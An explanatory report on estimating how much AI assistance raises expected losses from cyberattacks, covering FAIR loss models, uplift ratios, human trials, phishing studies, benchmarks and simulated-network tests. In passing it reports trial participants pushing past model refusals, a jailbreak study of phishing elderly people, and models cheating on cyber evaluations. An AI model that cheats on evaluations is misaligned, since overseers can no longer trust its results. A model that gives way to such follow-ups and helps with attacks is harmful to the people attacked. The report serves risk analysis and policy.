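# Estimating How Much AI Assistance Raises Expected Losses from Cyberattacks

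## How loss models break cyber risk into factors

Cyber risk quantification estimates how much money a firm, an industry or a country will lose to attacks on computer systems. Banks have done it for about two decades, mostly to decide which defences are worth paying for. AI models can now find flaws in software and write the code that exploits them, so researchers have more recently used the same methods to estimate how much more money victims lose each year if AI helps attackers.

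Tests of AI models do not directly measure how much AI assistance raises expected losses from cyberattacks. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, concludes that the most advanced models increase the speed, scale and complexity of attacks but also strengthen defence, and that the costs may favour attackers. Part of its evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models on 95 small hacking tasks, each with a planted flaw to find and exploit. Anthropic's model Mythos passed 68.6% of the expert-level tasks, a record at the time. To estimate losses in dollars from a pass rate, an analyst needs a model of how attacks lead to losses, and that model must take the pass rate as an input.

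Analysts use loss models to estimate expected annual loss, which is the average of all possible losses in a year, weighted by probability. A firm with a one in ten chance each year of losing $1 million, and no other exposure, has an expected annual loss of $100,000, although in any given year it loses either $1 million or nothing. Uplift is the change in performance or risk that AI assistance causes, compared with a stated baseline. In a loss model, the baseline is the set of values the analyst assumes for attackers who get no useful help from AI.

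Multiplying this year's losses by an uplift figure measured against "no AI" counts part of the uplift twice, since some attackers now use AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine loss models at the organisation SaferAI. Their baseline assumes that any AI attackers have fails even the easiest of the test tasks used to measure uplift, and most of their baseline statistics come from the two or three years before they wrote. Newer loss data fit that baseline less and less well.

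### The FAIR tree for one firm

The best-known standard for loss models is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which the risk specialist Jack Jones created in the 2000s. The current text, the FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". Multiplying the two gives the expected annual loss. The security writer Richard Bejtlich observed in TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on FAIR* (2007) that this product closely resembles the older annual loss expectancy, which is the yearly rate of an event times the loss from one event. FAIR's contribution is to break frequency and magnitude down into a tree of factors.

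Loss event frequency is the number of times per year that an attacker's actions cause a loss. It equals threat event frequency (how often someone acts in a way that could cause a loss) multiplied by susceptibility (the probability that such an act does cause one).

Threat event frequency divides again into contact frequency and probability of action. An attacker is "in contact" with a web application once he knows it exists and can reach it over the network. A rational attacker then decides whether to act based on the value, effort and risk he expects.

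Analysts derive susceptibility by comparing threat capability with resistance strength, which is how well the firm's defences stop attackers. They express both as percentiles of the whole population of attackers. If the attackers interested in a firm are spread evenly between the 50th and 75th percentiles of skill, and the firm's controls stop everyone up to the 74th, then one attacker in 25 gets through and susceptibility is 4%.

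Loss magnitude includes primary losses, which follow directly from the event, and secondary losses, which arise when customers, regulators or others react. Secondary losses do not always occur, so the analyst multiplies their size by the share of events that trigger them. The FAIR Institute sorts losses into six forms: lost productivity, response costs, replacement costs, fines and judgments, reputation damage, and lost competitive advantage.

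With invented numbers, the whole calculation for one firm looks like this:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threat event frequency | 50 contacts a year × 10% probability of action | 5 a year |
| Loss event frequency | 5 × 4% susceptibility | 0.2 a year |
| Loss magnitude | $150,000 primary + 50% × $300,000 secondary | $300,000 |
| Expected annual loss | 0.2 × $300,000 | $60,000 |

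A loss event frequency of 0.2 means one event every five years on average. The FAIR Institute also lets analysts state this factor as a probability, so one event in 20 years becomes a 5% chance in the next 12 months. The two numbers are close only when events are rare, because a firm can average two losses a year but a probability can't exceed 100%.

AI can enter this tree at several points. Automated scanning raises contact frequency, and reducing the effort that attackers expect raises the probability of action. Greater skill should raise susceptibility, but threat capability is a percentile rank, so if AI makes every attacker better by the same amount, nobody's rank changes. The analyst has to record the improvement as weaker resistance instead. In the example, if the firm's controls now stop attackers only up to the 72nd percentile, three in 25 get through. Susceptibility rises from 4%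 to 12% and the expected annual loss from $60,000 to $180,000. Resistance is hard to set by judgement because a change of only two percentile points here triples the expected loss.

The borders between factors are partly a matter of convention. *FAIR Cyber Risk Analysis for AI Part 2*, a 2023 guide by two FAIR consultants, Gust and Smilanich, estimates threat event frequency from the number of phishing emails that reach employees' inboxes and the share of employees who click. Susceptibility then depends on the controls an intruder meets after the click, so a more persuasive AI-written email raises threat event frequency. Another analyst could count a threat event when the attacker sends the email, and the same improvement would then raise susceptibility. The product of the factors is the same either way, provided the analyst counts the improvement only once.

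### From one firm to a whole economy

A security team wants to know its own firm's losses. Someone deciding whether to release an AI model, or how to regulate one, wants the losses of everyone whom attackers might reach. For that purpose Murray and colleagues use four factors:

Expected annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × success probability × loss per success

Multiplying the first two factors gives FAIR's threat event frequency, summed over all targets. Success probability, the chance that one attempt completes every step it needs, corresponds to FAIR's susceptibility, and loss per success corresponds to its loss magnitude. The effects of FAIR's contact frequency and probability of action are included in how many people attack and how often, so they are not separate factors here.

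*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits attack frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes, because AI could draw new people into crime by making it more rewarding and could also let existing criminals work faster. An analyst can infer little about one effect from evidence about the other. In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $500,000 of loss per success, which gives 100 successful attacks and $50 million of loss a year.

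A loss model for an economy requires different inputs from a model for a single firm. A firm can count the attacks it detects against itself, and it doesn't need to know how many groups launched them. The economy-wide formula requires the number of groups, which criminals don't disclose.

Deterrence also affects a single firm's losses differently from the economy's. In *Modelling cyber risk*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, a bank risk manager suggests that attackers may avoid a bank that merely looks strong, and cites a run of payment frauds concentrated on banks in emerging markets. Looking strong would then lower that bank's expected losses, but it would lower the economy's only to the extent that attackers give up instead of going elsewhere. Because attackers select their targets, the success probability has to be averaged over the targets they choose, not over all firms.

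Adding up firms' losses can also overstate what society loses. When customers leave a breached firm for its competitor, the competitor gains part of the revenue the firm loses, and a fine moves money from a company to a government. A modeller has to decide whether "loss" means harm to victims or a net cost to the economy, because the two can differ substantially for the same attack.

On the other hand, the average is a better guide to a year's actual losses at the larger scale. The firm in the first example loses nothing in most years, so its records are little help in checking an estimate of $60,000. In an economy with 100 successful attacks a year, total losses would be fairly close to the average each year, unless a few enormous losses dominate or one flaw exposes many firms at once.

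### Attacker levels and attack steps

Murray and colleagues build a separate model for each of nine scenarios, each with a specific type of attacker, type of target and method. A single figure for all attackers would mix teenagers with intelligence services. In the methodology paper, they count 560 possible combinations of the categories they started from, so the nine are a selection and their sum is not an estimate of all cybercrime.

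For the type of attacker they use operational capacity levels, a scale from OC1 to OC5 that researchers at the think tank RAND published in 2024. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce the definitions, each of which describes the largest operation that belongs to the level:

| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers |
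|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major criminal groups; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on top priorities |

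Strictly, the scale classifies operations rather than actors, and a state agency can run a cheap operation. Murray and colleagues use "OC3 actor" to mean one whose operations reach OC3 at most. The levels matter for uplift because AI could help an OC2 hacker in two ways. It could improve his OC2 attacks, which raises the success probability in that scenario, or let him mount OC3 attacks, which adds an attacker to a scenario where each success costs victims far more.

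To estimate success probability, modellers divide an attack into steps, usually taken from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Its tactics are attackers' objectives, such as getting initial access to a network or taking data out of it. Each tactic includes techniques, the specific methods of reaching the objective. Murray and colleagues worked with 14 tactics. There are now 15, because MITRE split "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" in April 2026 (MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates*, 2026). The October release also has 15 (MITRE ATT&CK's later *Updates*, 2026). Anyone comparing step-by-step estimates from before and after the split has to match the categories first.

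Murray and colleagues keep only the tactics whose failure would stop the attack in question. They treat each tactic as a step that either succeeds or fails, estimate its probability of success given that the previous step succeeded, and multiply these probabilities. Five steps at 80% each give an overall success probability of about 33%. They sometimes set preparatory steps, such as reconnaissance, to 100% and count failures there as fewer attempts, again to avoid counting one obstacle in two factors.

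### Ratios and logarithms

Since the four factors multiply, so do their changes. Write r1 for the number of attackers with AI divided by the number at baseline, and r2, r3 and r4 for the same ratio in attempts per attacker, success probability and loss per success. Then the expected annual loss grows by the ratio

R = r1 × r2 × r3 × r4

Apply some invented ratios to the $50 million example:

| Factor | Baseline | With AI | Ratio | Logarithm of ratio | Share of the increase |
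|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 125 | 1.25 | 0.22 | 16% |
| Attempts per attacker | 50 | 80 | 1.6 | 0.47 | 34% |
| Success probability | 2% | 4% | 2 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Loss per success | $500,000 | $500,000 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Expected annual loss | $50 million | $200 million | 4 | 1.39 | 100% |

The logarithms are there because each factor's contribution in dollars depends on the order in which the factors change. If the success probability doubles first, the loss rises from $50 million to $100 million, so that factor appears to add $50 million. If it doubles last, after the other changes have already brought the loss to $100 million, it appears to add $100 million. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, log R = log r1 + log r2 + log r3 + log r4, so each factor's share is the same in any order.

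Murray and colleagues derive this rule from Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. When the loss is a pure product of the factors and changes are measured in logarithms, this average is the logarithm of the factor's own ratio. They divide these logarithms by the sum of their absolute values, so a factor that fell has a negative share. No single one of the four factors was the main driver across their nine scenarios, and attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Most of the inputs came from language models prompted to act as security experts, and the researchers call their numbers illustrative.

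The formula for R also shows that a single uplift study is not enough to estimate the change in expected losses. If a study finds that AI assistance doubles the probability of success, r3 = 2, but expected losses double only if the other three ratios equal one. They may well not, because attackers who succeed more often have a reason to attack more often, and defenders have a reason to respond.

### Best guesses and averages

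So far each factor has had one value. In practice nobody knows the number of criminal groups, so an analyst will have a best guess and a range. Multiplying the best guesses usually gives the wrong average loss.

Multiplying the best guesses for each factor understates the average loss because the ranges are lopsided. The number of attackers, for example, cannot be below zero but may be several times the best guess. Suppose the best guess is 50 groups, the lowest plausible number 20 and the highest 320. Murray and colleagues describe such quantities with a PERT distribution, a bounded curve that peaks at the best guess m and has the mean (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a and b are the bounds. The mean here is (20 + 200 + 320) / 6 = 90 groups. If the best guess for loss per success is $200,000, with bounds of $100,000 and $1.5 million, the mean is $400,000. Assuming that each group succeeds once a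 year and the factors are independent, the best guesses multiply to $10 million a year, but the average is 90 × $400,000 = $36 million. In the cyber report, Murray, Quarks and colleagues describe combining best guesses directly as "statistically unsound".

Monte Carlo simulation accounts for the ranges by drawing a random value for each factor from its distribution and multiplying the values, then repeating this many thousands of times. The average of the results estimates the expected annual loss, and their spread shows how uncertain it is. An analyst can then report, for example, the probability that the expected annual loss exceeds $100 million.

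If the factors are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means, so calculating it requires no simulation. Simulation becomes useful when an analyst wants the whole distribution or when factors move together. For two factors X and Y, the mean of XY is the mean of X times the mean of Y, plus their covariance. An expert who thinks AI greatly increases the number of attackers may also think it greatly raises their success rate. If experts' estimates follow this pattern, the mean of the product is higher than the product of the means. To preserve such patterns, Murray and colleagues use one expert's values for all the factors in each simulation draw. They do not model the direct effect of easier attacks attracting more attackers.

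The spread in Murray and colleagues' simulations represents uncertainty about the average annual loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. They warn that the method probably understates total risk when losses have a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large losses account for much of the average.

The shape of a range can even reverse the sign of an uplift estimate. The baseline of 20, 50 and 320 groups has a mean of 90. If an estimator gives 40, 60 and 120 for the case with AI, the best guess rises by a fifth but the mean falls to 67. Something similar happened in two of the nine models, one of ransomware against large companies and one of state espionage, where expected losses fell when attackers gained AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the estimators' view that current AI tools would hinder these attackers, and partly to the narrower and more symmetrical ranges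 they gave compared with the baseline.

### Whether the inputs are guesswork

The long-standing objection to FAIR is that its results are only as good as its inputs. Bejtlich raised it in TaoSecurity in 2007, using the example in FAIR's introductory guide, in which a bank executive leaves a password on a sticky note and the analyst considers the cleaning crew as the threat. He considered the ratings of the crew's likely frequency of attack as "low" and its capability as "medium" to be guesses, and he counted five guesses in all behind the final result. "How can a framework that relies on arbitrary inputs produce non-arbitrary output?" he asked. He also asked whether anyone had tested the results against other methods. Some bankers agreed with him a decade later. *Modelling cyber risk* reports that FAIR was by then the most common approach among banks, yet JP Morgan's chief information security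 officer described modelling the loss from a particular cyber event as "at best, a guess".

Jones replies by distinguishing a guess from an estimate. In the FAIR Institute's *Is Cyber Risk Measurement Just "Guessing"?*, he describes asking people in an audience how tall he is. They say about six feet, but will not bet $1,000 on it. When he asks for a range they would bet their lives on, they say one inch to ten feet. They have no better data the second time, but they have stated their uncertainty honestly, and with some thought they can narrow the range until it is useful. In the FAIR Institute's *Is Cyber Risk Measurement Just Guessing? -- Part 2*, he also argues that everyone who assesses cyber risk faces the same shortage of data. A manager who rates a risk "medium" relies on the same thin evidence, and on a private model that no one else can inspect.

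This is a good answer to people who prefer red, amber and green ratings, but a weaker one to Bejtlich, because Jones argues from the logic of measurement and reports no test of FAIR's estimates against firms' later losses. Jones does concede, in the FAIR Institute post that closes the series, that the subtleties of the risk landscape can mislead experts.

Bejtlich's underlying question is whether dividing a problem into guessed parts makes the whole more accurate. The answer depends on how large the errors are and whether they are independent. Suppose an analyst typically gets each of four factors right to within a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically right to within a factor of four (on a logarithmic scale, errors grow with the square root of the number of factors, and 2^√4 = 4). If all four estimates are off by a factor of two in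 the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 16. Dividing the problem therefore helps when a direct guess at the total would typically be off by more than a factor of four and the estimates of the parts do not all share the same optimism or pessimism. Murray and colleagues see another drawback in very fine divisions, since experts who estimate narrow sub-steps may each have a different attack in mind, and the combined figure may describe no attack that could happen. The FAIR Institute does not require analysts to estimate the lowest-level factors in the tree, and lets them use recorded data instead of expert opinion wherever they have it.

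Some of the guesswork cancels out when estimating the effect of AI. If the baseline number of attackers is three times too high, it is three times too high both with and without AI, so R does not change. Converting R into dollars brings back the full error.

Poor baseline data cause larger errors in loss estimates when uplift is expressed in percentage points rather than as a ratio. Insurers and police see successful attacks, but hardly anyone records failed ones. Murray and colleagues list this gap among the main limits of their work. A count of 100 successes a year could come from 5,000 attempts with a 2% success rate or 50,000 attempts with a 0.2% success rate. If AI adds two percentage points to the success rate, losses double in the first case and rise to 11 times their original level in the second.

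## What studies of AI-assisted hacking measure

To estimate any of the four ratios, an analyst needs a measurement of attackers with AI and a comparable one of attackers without it. Researchers can't run that experiment on criminals. They study volunteers, people who receive emails, AI agents (models that run commands and react to the results) and attacks on simulated company networks. Each kind of study produces a different quantity, with a different use in a loss model:

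| Kind of study | Unit of observation | Comparison group | Usual outcome | Could inform | Cannot inform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human trial | One person or team | People without AI | Tasks solved, time taken | Success probability; attempts per attacker | How many people turn to crime |
| Phishing trial | One recipient | Recipients of other emails | Click rate | The step of getting into a network | Any later step |
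| Agent benchmark | One attempt at a task | Earlier models | Share of tasks solved | Single attack steps; cost per attempt | How much a person gains from AI |
| Simulated network | One run against a network | Earlier models | Steps completed, full takeovers | Success over a whole chain of steps | Success against active defenders |

None of these studies records what a victim loses, so evidence on loss per success has to come from elsewhere.

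### Trials comparing people with and without AI

Wan and colleagues at Meta ran an early human trial, published in *CyberSecEval 3* (2024). Their 62 volunteers were a mix of security experts and novices with technical jobs. They first attacked a practice target without AI, then a similar one with Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time. With the model, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and experts 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. Everyone used the AI second, so practice and tiredness may also have affected the comparison.

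The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later commissioned a larger trial from RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attack chains, each covering an operation from beginning to end. Half were randomly assigned access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants, but the estimated effects on completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant.

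A statistically insignificant result from a trial of this size is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Suppose half the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and roughly 30% of them finished. The 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 20 points either way, so a measured uplift of 18 points would be compatible with a true effect from slightly below zero to nearly 40 points. Halving that margin would take four times as many people. The harder chains are even less informative for a loss model, because when almost nobody succeeds in either group, the ratio of the two success rates is very imprecise.

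Aguirre and colleagues also measured how long participants took. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though again the differences were not statistically significant. These results could help estimate the number of attempts per attacker, since someone who needs half the time can attack twice as often. But the comparison covers only the people who finished, and AI may change who finishes. If AI helps slow novices finish when they would otherwise have given up, the measured speed-up is too small.

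AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain, which the researchers attribute to some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. Some of that help counts as an increase in the number of attackers or attempts, since it keeps people going who would have stopped. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages, so the trial measured the combined effect of the models and their safeguards.

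A trial from November 2026 found a much larger effect. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people and matched them in 20 pairs, mainly by their experience of penetration testing, which is attacking a network with its owner's permission and reporting the weaknesses found. They randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They chose this model partly because it seldom refused hacking tasks. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical network.

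All 40 participants got into the outer zone, the part of the network exposed to the internet. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI then demonstrated a weakness on a machine inside the network, compared with three of the 20 without it. The difference is 50 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 24 to 76 points if one ignores the matching. The success rate with AI was 4.3 times as high, with an interval of about 1.5 to 13. An analyst who used 4.3 in a loss model would have to include that whole range.

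The measured effect also depends on the outcome chosen. Yu and colleagues scored each finding from one to eight points for severity, and testers averaged 66 points with AI and 27 without, a ratio of 2.5. The ratio for the number of findings is 2.7. Internal access is the closest of these outcomes to success probability, since an intruder usually has to get past the outer zone before doing expensive damage. Among testers who got inside, those with AI had findings on an average of 7.8 machines, compared with 8.0 for those without. AI seems to have helped testers get in more than it helped them spread, although only three testers without AI got inside.

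Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, and 95% had used AI tools for that work in the previous 12 months. The group without AI in their trial therefore lacked tools that most practitioners already use. The measured ratio suits a loss model with a "no AI" baseline, not one based on this year's losses, which probably already reflect some AI use.

The newer trial can't show how much of the larger effect is due to better AI, because the two trials also differed in their participants, networks and type of AI tool. RAND's participants used 2025 models as chatbots, while Yu's directed an agent that carried out the attack itself. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) at RAND made a cleaner comparison by giving the challenges from RAND's human trial to Claude Code with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models.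 Claude Code solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. The researchers conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. That is plausible, but the retest had no novice participants. In one case, an agent built on progress that a different model had already made on the target, so not every attempt was independent.

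RAND's human trial was already out of date when it was published in May 2026, because the newest models it tested dated from August 2025. The success rate of OpenAI's models on hacking challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*, while RAND's participants were still at work. AISI tracks the length of the tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, it would nearly quadruple in the nine months between August 2025 and May 2026.

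Hacking contests provide larger samples, but the teams choose whether to use AI. In a capture-the-flag contest, players prove that they have broken into a system by retrieving a hidden piece of text. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of 120 AI-assisted teams at the NeuroGrid contest solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 teams without AI. The advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. Teams that set up an AI agent may also be more motivated, and the results can't separate the effect of motivation from the effect of AI.

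*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 players, mostly undergraduates, who had an AI assistant during a 24-hour university contest. It had no comparison group without AI. It found that poor instructions from the players often limited the results more than the model's reasoning did. The study also tested 12 combinations of agents and models on the same challenges without human help. The best combination scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost $96 in fees.

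People added more in the Yu trial. Working alone, the same agent scored 76 points, above the average for testers who had access to it, but it never got inside the network. Human direction may have mattered more because a penetration tester has to choose where to go next, while contest challenges have a stated goal. However, Yu and colleagues report only one run of the agent alone, and an agent that gets in on half its runs would have a 50% chance of failing that one. The disagreement matters for loss models because an attacker can run many agents at once if they need no direction. A trial of one person with one agent does not measure that.

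Volunteers also differ from criminals, which could bias the results in either direction. Volunteers attack a target that someone else chose and risk nothing if they fail. Criminals can pick weaker targets, buy tools from each other and take as long as they like. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, an announcement of research presented in June 2026, describes criminals who experiment with AI tools but, as far as the researchers can tell, get no real benefit from them. That could mean the gains in trials do not carry over to criminal work, or that criminals had not yet adopted the newer agents.

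In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) started from the loss model and worked out what trial result it would need as an input. They chose the share of moderately skilled hackers who, with AI and three months of full-time effort, could develop an exploit powerful enough for a major worm. They then asked experts to estimate losses assuming a study had found this share to be 25%. Such a study would take about 60 working days of each participant's time, whereas participants in the RAND and Yu trials had eight hours.

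### Field trials of AI-written phishing

Phishing trials measure what the targets do, not what the attackers do. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding et al., 2024) reports a trial that sent emails to 101 volunteers in four groups and counted who clicked the link. Generic phishing emails drew clicks from 12% of recipients. Emails that human experts tailored to each person drew clicks from 54%, and so did emails for which AI models did both the research and the writing. When a person checked and improved the AI's work, the rate was 56%.

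With about 25 people in each group, the 95% interval around 54% runs from roughly 34% to 73%. The trial is strong evidence that tailored emails work better than generic ones, but it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the AI and the experts.

The uplift in this trial depends on the baseline. AI multiplied the click rate by 4.5 for a criminal who used to send generic emails. For a group that already employed skilled writers, AI left the click rate unchanged but saved time, which belongs under attempts per attacker. A loss model with separate scenarios for weak and strong attackers would need a different click-rate multiplier for each.

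Heiding and Lermen, in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), sent emails written by newer chatbots to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. That rate can't be compared with the 54% from 2024, because the recipients and the emails both differed. The study also doesn't measure uplift, because no group received human-written emails.

Click rates are also measured per recipient, while an attacker may need only one click per firm. Suppose an attacker emails 20 employees. If each clicks independently with a probability of 12%, the chance of at least one click is already 92%. Raising the individual rate to 54% brings that chance to nearly 100%, so multiplying the rate per recipient by 4.5 multiplies the chance for the firm by less than 1.1. The higher rate helps more when the attacker can reach only one or two useful people. In either case, a click completes only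 part of one step in the attack. The firm's mail filter may remove the email first, and an employee who clicks may not enter a password.

### AI agents on benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks whose answers are checked automatically. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks as inputs to their nine loss models, so current scores matter directly to their loss estimates. Cybench has 40 tasks from capture-the-flag contests, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

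Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved all 35 Cybench tasks in Anthropic's test on the first attempt, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber part of the model's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks). By July, the five cyber evaluations in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 no longer included Cybench.

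Once an AI model solves every task in a benchmark, the benchmark can't show how much better a stronger one is. Both score 100%, so a loss model that takes the score as its input returns the same expected loss for both. The scale in Murray and colleagues' models ends at an AI that reliably performs every task in the two benchmarks. The strongest AI models now do so on Cybench.

*BountyBench* (Zhang et al., 2025) was further from saturation when it was introduced. The best agent at finding flaws found 12.5% of them without help, while the best at exploiting flaws succeeded with 67.5% of them when given a description. The gap is more useful to a modeller than either figure alone, because it shows that finding flaws held agents back more than exploiting them. But these figures describe models from early 2025, and are no guide to how Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, would perform on the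 benchmark. Developers now emphasise other tests, and for Mythos 5.1 Anthropic highlights results on ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym.

In the newer tests, the apparent uplift depends on how difficult the tasks are. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, and the next-best score listed was 78.5%. On a version labelled June–August 2026, Astra scored 39% and the next-best score was 11.5%. Astra's score was thus 1.3 times the next-best score on the first version and 3.4 times on the second. Neither figure is the ratio of success probabilities in real attacks, which would depend on how closely criminals' problems resemble the easier or the harder tasks.

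Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, combined the public results and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the lead came from newer tests, including ExploitGym, ExploitBench and AISI's simulated networks, so an analyst relying on Cybench would have missed most of it.

Scores also depend on how the tester runs the benchmark. AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changes both a model's measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. It also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a model can give a correct answer without carrying out the attack. Testers can check for this by reading the record of each attempt, but a published pass rate may not reflect that.

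Criminals may also lack access to the tested model. As noze points out, OpenAI measured Astra's highest cyber scores without the public version's safeguards. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic, 2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity safeguards, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has approved. These safeguards do not protect against models whose weights anyone can download and modify. In mid-2026 AISI found that two recent models of that kind performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. A restricted model's score may therefore indicate what criminals will be able to use months later, though defenders will have had the same months to prepare.

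In a loss model, benchmark results are most useful for estimating how well AI performs single steps, such as finding a flaw or writing an exploit, and how much an attempt costs. Because benchmarks compare models with each other, they don't measure uplift, which is how much AI assistance improves on what a person could do unaided. Murray and colleagues asked experts to use their judgement to estimate uplift from benchmark results.

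### Attacks on simulated networks

Tests on simulated networks, also called cyber ranges, require a model to complete a series of steps in order, so they come closest to measuring the success probability in the loss formula. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks.

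*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May 2026. The new version solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. The success rate on "The Last Ones" was double the first version's, but chance could account for the difference. With ten attempts per version, the 95% interval is about 7% to 65% for the first version and 26% to 88% for the newer one.

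The average number of steps completed is a poor guide to the chance of finishing. A model that always fails at step 23 completes 22 steps on average and never takes over the network. Small changes in reliability at each step also have a large effect on the chance of finishing a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model would need a 96.3% success rate on each step to finish 30% of the time, and 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. An analyst using cyber range results in a loss model would want to know where each run stopped, because the attacks in the loss model may not include the same obstacles.

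Most of these ranges have nobody trying to stop the attack. Anthropic named this as a limitation of its own simulated-network research, since networks without active defences are easier to compromise. In a real firm, someone may notice the intruder and cut off access, and each extra step in the attack gives the firm another chance to do so. Takeover rates from undefended ranges therefore probably overstate the chance of success against a well-defended firm, but they may be reasonably accurate for small firms where nobody monitors the network.

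Evidence on stealth suggests that defenders still matter against the strongest models. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 100% success rate on network attack tasks, up from 94% for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that require evading detection, Astra's success rate was 52% and Sol's was 51%. If an attack needs both skills, getting better at network attacks alone adds little to the chance of success.

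Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, meaning systems with every available protection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), however, assigns Astra to the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability and states that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The two assessments are compatible if "well-protected" is a lower standard than "fully hardened". A loss model would need data on how many firms meet each standard.

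Independent public results may become harder to get. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI did not take part in testing Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time Anthropic had left it out. In the United States, federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for testing the most capable models, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). Insurers and outside researchers would not be able to use classified scores in their loss estimates.

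Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests in which skilled people defend the network while the AI attacks it. These are considerably more complex and expensive than tests without defenders, and the result depends on the defenders' skill. An analyst would need results from defenders of several skill levels to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed against firms with different defences.

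## How AI changes the number of attacks

Expected losses depend on how many attempts attackers make as well as on each attempt's probability of success, which tests against live defenders would estimate better. Murray and colleagues define "volume uplift" as the number of attempts with AI divided by the number at baseline, which equals r1 × r2. In their nine models, it was largest for phishing by amateurs and data theft by individual professional hackers. For state espionage, it was below one with the AI of late 2025, meaning fewer attempts than at baseline.

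AI can raise the number of attacks of a given type in three ways: people who couldn't carry out the attack before become able to, existing attackers make more attempts, or attackers switch to it from another crime. Switching also reduces the number of other crimes, so it may leave the total unchanged.

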